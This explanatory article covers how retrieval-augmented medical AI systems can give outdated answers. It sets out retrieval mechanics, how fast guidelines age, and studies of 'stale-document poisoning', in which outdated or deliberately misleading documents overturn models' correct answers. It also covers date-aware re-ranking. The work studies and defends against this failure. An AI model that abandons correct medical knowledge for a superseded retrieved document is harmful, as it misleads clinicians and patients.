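# Outdated, incomplete and local sources in retrieval-augmented medical AI

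## How medical retrieval systems work and how their sources can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model retrieves documents and then writes its answer from them. Developers have applied it widely in medicine, mostly to answer clinical questions from research papers and guidelines. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, is one example. The documents a system can search are its corpus. Good answers depend on the language model, the search and the corpus, and a medical corpus can contain advice that the publisher has since withdrawn.

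### From question to answer

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses one clinical question to show how medical verdicts change: does long-term antibiotic use help prevent recurrent urinary tract infections in children? Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which collect and appraise all the research on one question. In 2011 its reviewers found that large, properly randomised trials were still needed. By 2019 they concluded that long-term antibiotics may reduce repeat infections in children who have already had one, though the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against bacterial resistance.

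The simplest medical RAG systems follow an "index-retrieve-generate" sequence (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine*). Indexing starts with the choice of documents. Of the 251 studies in that review, 90 used biomedical literature from databases such as PubMed and 68 used clinical guidelines; others used web pages, health records or textbooks. A corpus can also come from a single publisher. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for querying the guidelines of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). For the antibiotics question, suppose a developer downloads every Cochrane abstract from PubMed. The corpus then includes both the 2011 and the 2019 reviews.

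Software next cuts each document into passages, the short pieces that the system retrieves and shows to the model. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists one system that used passages of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with an overlap of 200 tokens so that a sentence cut off in one passage appears whole in another. The date, version number and any notice of withdrawal usually appear at the start of a document, so later passages lack them unless the developer attaches them.

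An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have similar vectors. Searching by these vectors is called dense retrieval. Yang and colleagues could identify the retrieval method in 224 studies. Of these, 189 used only dense retrieval, 11 used only sparse retrieval, which matches the words themselves, and 24 combined the two.

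When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector *q* as well. The retriever, the component that finds candidate passages, compares *q* with the vector *p* of each passage. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their direction counts. As *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes, the retriever then keeps the *k* items with the highest cosine, where the developer chooses *k*.

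In this invented example, each vector has four numbers, which stand for urinary infection, antibiotics, children and drug resistance (real vectors are far longer and have no such tidy labels). The question is (1, 1, 1, 0). The passage from the 2011 review is (3, 3, 2, 0), the passage from 2019, which also discusses resistance, is (3, 3, 2, 1), and a passage about adults is (3, 3, 0, 0). Their cosines with the question are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.82. The adult passage ranks last, as it should, but the 2011 passage ranks above the 2019 one because the newer passage also covers drug resistance, which is not in the question.

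Many systems add a re-ranker, which examines each top-ranked passage together with the question and reorders the list before the model reads it. Developers can add criteria other than relevance at this stage. *Re3* (2025), for example, describes a re-ranker that learns how much weight to give time for each query. A re-ranker that scores only relevance could well leave the 2011 passage first, since it does address the question.

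Finally, the system puts the top passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer with citations. If the 2011 passage ranks first, the answer may be that the evidence is insufficient and larger trials are needed. A doctor who follows the citation will find a real Cochrane review that supports this answer.

### Similarity and validity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two texts match in subject matter. It does not measure whether a passage is current, whether the trials behind it were sound, or whether it applies to a particular child, because those facts lie outside the two texts being compared.

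An embedding model processes dates along with the other words, so a date in the text can shift its vector slightly, but this gives newer text no systematic advantage. *TEMPS* (2026), a paper on searching by time, notes that the usual encoders do not learn temporal distinctions in training, and *TempRetriever* (2025) finds that standard dense retrievers do not explicitly encode time. *TEMPS* also points out that cosine similarity is symmetric (A scores the same against B as B does against A), so it cannot express a one-way relation such as a day falling within a year. Replacement is also a one-way relation, so the similarity score between the 2011 review and the 2019 review cannot show which one replaced the other.

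Similarity search may also fail to distinguish successive editions of a guideline that share most of their wording. *Facts as First Class Objects* describes the general problem, in which retrieved items closely resemble both the question and one another. It proposes measuring how tightly the items cluster and switching to exact matching above a threshold.

### Why developers turned to retrieval

Without retrieval, a system has only model memory, which is what a language model learned in training and can state unaided. Model memory does not include medical research published after training ends. Yang and colleagues list this first among the limitations that led developers to use retrieval. They also note that a model alone has no access to a patient's record or a hospital's own guidelines.

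To measure how outdated language models' stored medical knowledge is, Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, turn each review's objectives into a question and its conclusions into one of three labels (supported, refuted or not enough information). The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 question-answer pairs. More than one review covered 1,535 of the questions, and the verdict had changed for 512 of those, a third, which form a second dataset called MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 labels by hand. In a sample of 100 from the larger set, they judged 92% of the labels and 95% of the questions correct.

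Eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, then answered from memory. On the full dataset, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and were averaged over the three labels, ranged from 36.5 to 45.7 out of 100. On the changed questions, the researchers scored each model against both the outdated and the latest verdicts. Six of the eight scored higher against the outdated ones. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 34.1 against the outdated verdicts and 31.1 against the latest. Llama 3.3 was an exception, scoring 26.7 against the outdated verdicts and 34.1 against the latest.

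These differences are mostly small. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases, and random guessing among three labels would produce it about a third of the time. Other findings in the study are better evidence that the knowledge models store in training goes out of date. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the end of training cannot explain most of this decline. In Dolma, the public training corpus of the OLMo model, the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of recent ones. The models also cited older work by name. For example, Mistral 24B stated that probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease of premature babies, and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. The 2023 edition of that review withdrew the endorsement and called for more trials.

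Newer models are more accurate, but they still sometimes choose outdated recommendations. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions based on differences between successive editions of medical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Across models, accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because established guidelines have had more time to be mentioned in training data.

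Retrieval helps to a limited extent. When Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the first PubMed result to the prompt, the F1 scores of five models on the changed questions rose by between 3.2 and 16.2 points, but the highest score was still only 42.2. Guan and colleagues tested more elaborate search tools and found effects ranging from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%.

### How fast medical guidance ages

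A corpus is easier to update than a model, but someone has to update it as its documents go out of date. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) checked 100 reviews for signs that they needed updating, such as a change in the statistical significance of a main result, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or new information about harm. The median time to the first sign was 5.5 years. A sign appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews, and before publication for 7%. Signs appeared sooner for reviews on cardiovascular topics than for the rest.

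Guidelines age at a similar pace. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) examined 17 American guidelines, estimated that about half were out of date after 5.8 years, and recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. Three years would be far too long in a fast-moving field. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 1,182 recommendations that NICE kept under continuous review during the pandemic. The recommendations lasted a median of 739 days, and those about drugs a median of 335 days, although some updates only tidied wording or links. An earlier analysis found a median lifespan of 60 months for ordinary NICE guidelines.

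A source's age alone is a poor test of whether it is still valid. *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (American College of Cardiology, 2014) summarises a study in which Mark Neuman and colleagues checked whether 619 strong recommendations in American cardiology guidelines survived into the next edition. Of these, 80% were retained, 9.2% were downgraded or reversed, and 10.8% were omitted. The share retained ranged from 15.4% to 94.1% across guidelines, and recommendations supported by several randomised trials lasted better than those based on opinion. A rule that deleted everything older than five years would discard much sound advice and still keep drug recommendations that had gone out of date within a year.

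The lack of a new edition does not show whether a review is still current. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, counted 8,477 Cochrane reviews and found that 64.3% had never been updated. Some of these have fallen behind the evidence, while others remain correct because no important new study has appeared. Old reviews stay in use either way. *Citation of updated and co-published Cochrane Methodology Reviews* cites a finding that a quarter of Cochrane reviews were still being cited ten years after their last update. The date on which a recommendation stops applying, its validity boundary, generally depends on later research, so the original document cannot state it and someone has to add it to the corpus afterwards.

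### Source, search and reading errors

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the cause may be the documents, the search or the model's use of the search results.

In a source error, the document is wrong for the case. If the corpus holds only the 2011 antibiotics review, the retriever can find it and the model can report it faithfully, but the doctor will not learn of the 2019 conclusion. In a search error, the right document is in the corpus but the system does not retrieve it, for example because the 2019 review ranks sixth and the model receives five passages. In a reading error, the model receives the right document but misuses it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, supplied updated guideline evidence directly to models. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses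 but fully incorporated it in 58.5%.

The distinction matters because each kind of error needs a different fix. A better retriever can't find a current guideline that isn't in the corpus, and adding the guideline does little good if the model fails to account for the change. Errors can also combine. When the corpus contains both antibiotics reviews, the older one may not be marked as replaced (a source error), the retriever may rank it above the newer one (a ranking error), and the model may follow it despite receiving both (a reading error).

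Published evaluations often cannot separate these causes, because an overall accuracy figure does not show which step caused a wrong answer. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of these systems in health care. Only 47 tested retrieval on its own, and 41 tested whether answers were faithful to the retrieved evidence.

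Source errors themselves come from several different faults in a corpus:

- Superseded guidance was valid when issued, but its publisher has since withdrawn, narrowed or replaced it. In the worst case it causes stale-document poisoning, where an outdated document makes a model wrong on a question that it answers correctly without retrieval.
- Conflicting documents give different answers to the same question, often because they date from different years, and the corpus contains nothing to say which should prevail.
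- A retracted paper can remain in a corpus, or in a copy of it, after the journal has disowned the findings. An official web page can also change after publication, so that a trusted address no longer carries the advice that earned the trust.
- Missing documents leave a coverage gap, a question that users ask and the corpus does not answer. The retriever will usually return the nearest passages anyway, and these may concern another drug or another group of patients.
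- Local guidance is correct for the hospital or country that wrote it and may be wrong elsewhere. Differences in drug supply or staffing are one reason, but guideline bodies also weigh evidence differently: McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007), in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?*, note that their recommendations often disagree even when they cite the same trials.

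## An outdated recommendation that overturns a correct answer

In stale-document poisoning, a retrieved document with outdated advice can cause a model to answer wrongly when it would have given the current advice without retrieval. To measure how often this happens, *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, showed language models the old version, and counted the correct answers that turned wrong.

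### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

One medical change Ahmed and colleagues cite concerns beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Doctors have prescribed them routinely after heart attacks since the 1980s, when early trials found a marked reduction in deaths. *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* recounts that those trials predate statins and modern methods of reopening blocked arteries. The trials also mixed patients whose hearts still pumped well with patients whose hearts had weakened. They rarely followed anyone for more than a year, yet doctors came to prescribe the drugs for life.

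Cardiologists measure the heart's pumping strength by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle pumped out with each beat. A value of 50% or more counts as preserved. The American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025) summarises a pooled analysis of five recent trials with 17,801 patients whose ejection fraction was preserved. Over a median of 3.6 years, beta-blockers did not reduce deaths, heart attacks or heart failure. A separate pooled analysis did find a benefit for patients with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, concludes that guidelines should drop routine use for patients with a preserved ejection fraction and no other reason to take the drug. Jernberg co-authored one of the five trials.

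Guidelines disagree on routine beta-blocker use after a heart attack when heart function is preserved. The 2025 Australian guideline, which the limbic quotes in *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI*, advises doctors to consider withholding the drugs. The 2025 American guideline acknowledged the first of the new trials but left its recommendation unchanged, and the 2023 European guideline supports routine use regardless of ejection fraction. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Chinnatambi, Sakowski and colleagues, June 2026) stated that most guidelines still recommended routine use for these patients.

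A document that recommends routine beta-blockers conflicts with recent trials, but it conflicts with official guidance only in some countries. If a benchmark assigns one correct answer to each question, its answer on beta-blockers depends on whether it is based on the trials or a guideline, and on whose guideline is used.

### Measuring the damage

Of the 317 reversals, 87 come from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software documentation and 70 from the policies of online platforms. Each item has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer, and one document supporting each answer. The researchers wrote the documents themselves, using content from dated official sources. Every document has a short header with the year, followed by the recommended action. In this format, an item on beta-blockers would pair a document recommending them for every heart attack patient with a later one recommending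 against routine use when the ejection fraction is preserved.

A model first answers the question with no document. If it gives the current answer, it answers again with the outdated document in its prompt. Another model, GPT-4o, judges whether each answer is current, superseded or unclear. It agreed with the final human label on 96% of 50 medical answers, but the labellers were doctoral students. The sources are harder to check than the labels, because the researchers' software could archive only 39 of the 87 official medical pages. The others blocked it or were unavailable.

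The poisoning rate is the share of a model's correct answers that the outdated document overturns:

*P* = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ], summed over every question *i* in *E*

*E* is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval, and |*E*| is its size. For each question *i* in *E*, *a*ᵢ is the model's answer after it receives the outdated document and *y*ᵢ is the current answer. The term 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ] is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, so the sum counts the overturned answers. An unclear answer counts as overturned.

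GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own. After it received the outdated document, 74 of those answers were no longer correct:

*P* = 74 / 83 = 0.89

The 95% confidence interval runs from 81% to 94%. GPT-5.5 had correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in every field without help, so good knowledge of current medicine gave it little protection.

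The formula leaves out questions that a model gets wrong without retrieval, so the rate covers only damage done by retrieval, and each model is scored on a different set of questions. In medicine, the set ranged from 51 questions for the smallest model in the main comparison to 83 for GPT-5.5. Twelve models again did worse on recent changes, answering 61% to 90% of them correctly, compared with 88% to 100% of a control set of 33 long-established medical reversals.

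### What the prompt contributes

The wording around the document had a large effect. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) with about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. When the document had a neutral header that gave only the year, and the models got no instruction about how to use it, Llama changed 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) and Qwen changed 19 of 51 (37%).

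The researchers then added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation," and the rates rose to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. In each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none improved. Without the instruction, calling the document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but had no clear effect on Llama. The label made no detectable difference to either model once the prompt included the instruction.

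A model that gives the old answer after this instruction is doing what the prompt requires, so the higher figures partly measure how well models follow instructions. The figures from neutral prompts are better evidence of how models treat an outdated document by default.

Developers have a reason to write such an instruction, because it works very well when the document is current. Using the same wording, Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date document for each of the 87 medical questions. The models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong, and no correct answer became wrong. For example, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 35 of its 36 errors. An instruction to follow the documents therefore makes the model's accuracy depend largely on whether the corpus is up to date.

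The correction and poisoning rates are not perfectly comparable, because the correction rate covers questions the model did not initially answer correctly, while the poisoning rate covers those it did. Even so, the models replaced most of their correct medical answers with the answer in the old document.

Medicine had the highest poisoning rate for every model in the main comparison. These are the results with the instruction to follow the document:

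| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |

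GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern, with rates of 26% in law, 13% in platform policy and 11% in software, although the last two figures are each based on fewer than 20 questions. Larger models were no safer overall, and in medicine they did worse than smaller models of the same family. The study does not establish why models do so badly in medicine. The questions differ between fields in difficulty and in how widely people have discussed each change, and either could affect how readily a model changes its answer.

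### The same document on two dates

The experiments so far compare documents with different content, so they cannot show whether a model takes account of a document's validity. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old recommendation stopped applying. They kept the old document, question, answer options and instructions the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked.

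In an invented example, a 2015 guideline recommends routine beta-blockers, and its publisher withdraws the recommendation on 1 March 2025. A model that takes validity into account should follow the guideline for a question dated 2020, when the recommendation still applies, but change its answer for a question dated 2026, when the old answer is wrong.

The applicability gap measures how much a model does so:

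*G* = *R*(valid) − *R*(superseded)

*R*(valid) is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer while the document still applies, and *R*(superseded) is the share on which it gives the old answer once the document has been superseded. A model scores 1 if it always switches correctly and 0 if it ignores the date, whether it always follows the document or never does.

Each model received the questions in three formats. In one, the prompt contained only the document's date and the date of the question. The other two also stated the validity boundary (1 March 2025 in the example), one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

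| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, the two large models made the required switch on 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. With a stated boundary, Qwen2.5-72B switched on all 50 whether the boundary appeared in a sentence or a table, while Llama-3.1-70B switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

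Models may do poorly with dates alone because they often don't know when recommendations changed. A prompt that contains "2015" and "2026" doesn't show that anything changed in 2025, so the model has to know this from training. When Guan and colleagues asked models what earlier editions of medical guidelines had recommended, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of the level the same models reached on current editions. If the prompt states the boundary, the model only has to compare two dates.

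The comparison also helps show where the error comes from. When the boundary is missing, the fault lies largely in the source, which lacks a fact the model needs. If a small model still gives the withdrawn advice with the boundary in the prompt, the model has misread it. The result supports storing validity dates with each document, provided the model is capable enough to use them.

Doubt about a document also did not reliably stop a model from following it. Ahmed and colleagues separately asked the two small models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated documents uncertain and only one superseded. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current documents, which limited the label's value. The researchers compared these labels with the models' answers under the instruction to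 follow the document. Qwen got 36 of 49 questions wrong that it had answered correctly unaided and whose outdated document it had labelled uncertain. The equivalent figure for Llama, which had labelled the documents superseded, was 35 of 53.

The researchers also examined the calculations inside the two large models. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question and copied the model's internal state at that date from one prompt into the other. This transferred essentially all of the date's effect on the answer, while the same swap at the document's own date changed almost nothing. They traced part of the effect to particular attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The same heads also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeds a threshold, so the models seem to judge validity with components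 they use to compare values in general. The analysis used at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched its answer correctly. It does not show that the same components control free-text answers in a working system.

### Re-ranking by date

Another approach is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker that takes the four passages most similar to the question and gives each one a new score:

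*s* = 0.5 × cos(*q*, *d*) + 0.5 × *r*(*d*) + 0.1 × *I*(*d*)

The first term is the cosine similarity between the question *q* and the document *d*. The second, *r*(*d*), is the document's recency on a scale from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about replacement. For example, the summary of the 2025 Australian heart guideline by Brieger, Cullen and colleagues (2026) states that the guideline replaces the 2016 edition.

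In an invented collection that runs from 2005 to 2025, a 2015 passage recommending routine beta-blockers has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the question, and a 2025 passage recommending against them has a similarity of 0.86. Similarity alone puts the older passage first. Its recency is 0.5, so its new score is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The newer passage has a recency of 1, so it scores 0.43 + 0.50 = 0.93 and moves to the top, even without the bonus for replacement language.

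The method can also rank passages wrongly. If someone has swapped the two dates, the outdated passage scores 0.95 and the current one 0.68, which is worse than ignoring dates altogether. A 2025 passage on a loosely related subject, with a cosine of only 0.50, would score 0.75 and outrank the 2015 passage even if the 2015 advice were still valid. Limiting the re-ranker to the four most similar passages reduces this second risk. *When Old Facts Return* (2026), a study of memory in retrieval systems, also warns that sorting by recency can sacrifice relevance.

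To test the re-ranker, the researchers put one current and two outdated documents for each question into the collection. They then compared the answers with those from ordinary dense retrieval:

| Field and model | Wrong answers, correct dates | Wrong answers, no dates |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
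| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The smallest reduction, for Qwen2.5-7B in medicine, was not statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes was significant, and in one case poisoning increased. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields, whereas ordinary retrieval sometimes did.

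These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier poisoning rates. The study kept 1,496 answers from this test, exactly the number expected from testing 187 questions (87 medical and 100 legal) with two models, two ranking methods and two date conditions. The percentages therefore seem to include questions that the models already got wrong without retrieval.

Even with correct dates, more than half of the answers in every row were still wrong. In a simpler, idealised experiment, a strict rule favouring the newest document had cut poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. Ahmed and colleagues treat that result as a proof of principle and the smaller gains as the realistic estimate.

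### From the test to working systems

The main poisoning comparison used open models from 2024, and GPT-5.5 was the only recent model given the poisoning test. Related work suggests that newer models still tend to follow documents that contradict answers they would otherwise get right. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five could answer correctly. The models also received documents that a language model had written to argue for a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions about health, psychology and economics, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases. Across all the question sets, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict.

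Luo and colleagues also found that models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This suggests that models may miss outdated guidance, which tends to be plausible because experts once endorsed it. However, the documents were invented, so the study cannot show whether a model would recognise that a publisher had withdrawn a real recommendation. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) is a far larger medical test, with 10,932 questions, but it has the same limit because it pairs them with false claims.

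Ahmed and colleagues' documents have real content, but each is a one-line recommendation without the explanations, exceptions and references of a guideline. Those details could make an outdated passage either more persuasive or easier to recognise. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments, one in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time and one in which they followed the document 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to how coherent the evidence was. In its own tests, models that saw only a contradicting document followed it at least 95% of the time in nearly all cases. The 30% and 37% from the neutral prompt may therefore be too low for longer and better-argued documents.

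A working system usually supplies several passages, and some of them may be current. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, built such a system from 14 textbooks and 109 American and European heart guidelines and consensus documents, dated 2012 to 2024. It gave the model up to 15 passages for each of 449 examination questions. Older guidance could easily appear beside newer guidance, yet retrieval raised the scores of all 14 models. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 80.9% to 84.9%.

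That is a net gain of about 18 questions, which could mean that GPT-4o corrected 18 wrong answers and lost no correct ones, or that it corrected 40 and lost 22. The poisoning rate measures only the losses, and only when an outdated document reaches the model on its own. How often that happens depends on the corpus and the search, and Ahmed and colleagues did not estimate it. If it happened on one in every hundred medical questions that GPT-5.5 can answer unaided, then at a poisoning rate of 89% the model would lose just under one correct answer per hundred.

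## Old and new studies retrieved together

Researchers call it a medical reversal when trials show that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser treatment. The older studies that supported the practice stay in the literature, so a search can return them alongside the new trials. Just after a reversal, a handful of new papers may contradict decades of older ones.

Reversals are common. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read ten years of original articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) reversed it and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials (13%). This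 share is lower partly because it includes trials of new treatments; among the 1,644 trials of established practices, it was 24%.

New trials can also be wrong. The reviewers began with 415 apparent reversals and dropped 19 because systematic reviews contradicted them. For another 109, the systematic reviews were inconclusive.

### Stents for stable angina

Stable angina is chest pain that comes on with exertion, when narrowed arteries cannot supply the heart with enough blood. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a doctor opens a narrowed artery with a catheter and usually leaves a stent, a small mesh tube, to hold it open. In the Sensible Medicine essay *Behind the Magic*, the student Alex Knapp uses stents to argue that AI search tools are likely to miss recent reversals.

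In COURAGE, the first of the two main trials, Boden, O'Rourke and colleagues randomly assigned 2,287 patients to drugs and lifestyle changes, either alone or with PCI (*Optimal Medical Therapy with or without PCI for Stable Coronary Disease*, 2007). At 4.6 years, an estimated 19.0% of the PCI group and 18.5% of the other group had died or had a nonfatal heart attack. PCI did relieve symptoms sooner. After one year, 66% of the PCI group and 58% of the other group were free of angina, but by five years the figures were 74% and 72%.

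COURAGE left open whether patients with a more severe shortage of blood to the heart would benefit. *Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease* (Maron, Hochman and colleagues, 2020) reported the results of the ISCHEMIA trial, which enrolled 5,179 patients with a moderate or severe shortage. Half were assigned to have their arteries examined and, where feasible, treated at the outset, and the rest started with medical therapy alone. After five years, 16.4% of the first group and 18.2% of the second had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or another serious cardiac event, a difference that chance could explain. In the trial, 145 patients in the first group and 144 in the second died. The event rates depended on how the researchers defined a heart attack. About a quarter of the patients whose arteries were treated in the first group had bypass surgery,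 so ISCHEMIA was not purely a test of stents.

The reversal also doesn't apply to every patient. Boden and colleagues note that PCI reduces deaths and heart attacks in patients with acute coronary syndromes, the emergencies that include heart attacks. Both trials excluded patients with severe angina that persisted despite treatment. A passage that recommends stents may therefore be outdated, or it may be correct advice for a different kind of patient.

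Guidelines already advised starting with medical therapy before COURAGE, so the trial did not overturn official guidance. Yet about 85% of PCI procedures were elective and in stable patients. In 2007, a system retrieving from guidelines could have given sound advice while one retrieving from papers gave a more mixed picture.

Knapp claims, without giving a count, that a search in the years after COURAGE would have found more papers for stenting than against it. Other reversals make the claim plausible. *Persistence of contradicted claims in the literature* (2007) examined articles that cited two 1993 studies that reported major heart benefits from vitamin E. Large trials later contradicted those studies, but in 2005 half of the citing articles were still favourable. For the claim that beta-carotene protects against cancer, the share was 62.5% a decade after trials refuted it. These samples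 contain only articles that cited the original claims, so they probably overstate support in the literature as a whole.

### Ten older papers and two newer ones

In this invented example, a doctor asks whether a patient with stable angina should have a stent. The corpus has ten older papers that favour stents and two newer trials that found no reduction in deaths or heart attacks. The retriever keeps the five documents with the highest cosine similarity to the question. The older papers score from 0.90 down to 0.72 in steps of 0.02, and the newer trials score 0.87 and 0.79.

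The five highest scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.84, so the model receives four older papers and one trial. The trials are slightly closer to the question on average (0.83, compared with 0.81), but the older view dominates only because more papers support it.

The same happens if all twelve papers are equally relevant and small differences in wording decide their order at random. There is then a 32% chance that neither trial reaches the top five, a 53% chance that exactly one does, and a 15% chance that both do. The older papers outnumber the trials three to two even when both trials are present.

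Wording can also cause a retriever to miss relevant studies. Neither the COURAGE abstract nor the ISCHEMIA abstract contains the word "stent," so an exact-word search for that term would match neither. An embedding model may recognise that "percutaneous coronary intervention" and "revascularization" concern the same treatment, but a retriever that matches exact words would not.

A re-ranker that favours recent papers, like the one Ahmed and colleagues built, could help bring the trials into the top five. But a model given a trial alongside the four older papers could still base its answer on the older ones, although a large randomised trial should usually outweigh several weaker studies.

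### Medicine leaflets and PubMed abstracts

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tested what happens when retrieved abstracts disagree. They took patient information leaflets for 1,476 medicines from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator. They turned six standard headings into questions, such as "How do I use abacavir?", which gave 8,856 questions, and used the leaflet text as the correct answers.

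The researchers then searched PubMed and retrieved about 400,000 records from 1975 to 2025. For each question, they built a pool of up to 20 abstracts spread across publication years, taking the most cited abstract from each year first. They retrieved abstracts for only 1,074 of the medicines, so at most 6,444 of the questions had any abstracts.

To score contradiction, software split each abstract into sentences and paired sentences from different abstracts if their cosine similarity was at least 0.75. A classifier trained to compare medical statements then estimated the probability that the two sentences in each pair contradict each other. The score for two abstracts *a* and *b* is the highest probability among their sentence pairs:

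*C*(*a*, *b*) = max *P*(sentence *s* contradicts sentence *t*), with *s* from *a* and *t* from *b*

An abstract's overall score is its average against the other abstracts in a pool of *n*:

*C̄*(*d*) = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ *C*(*d*, *d′*), summed over every other abstract *d′*

Five language models answered from five abstracts at a time under three conditions. The abstracts were those with the highest contradiction scores, those with the lowest, or those that ranked highest on a measure the researchers labelled "most similar." The main results use ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words an answer shares with the reference text on a scale from 0 to 1:

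| Model | Most similar | Most contradictory | Least contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.140 |

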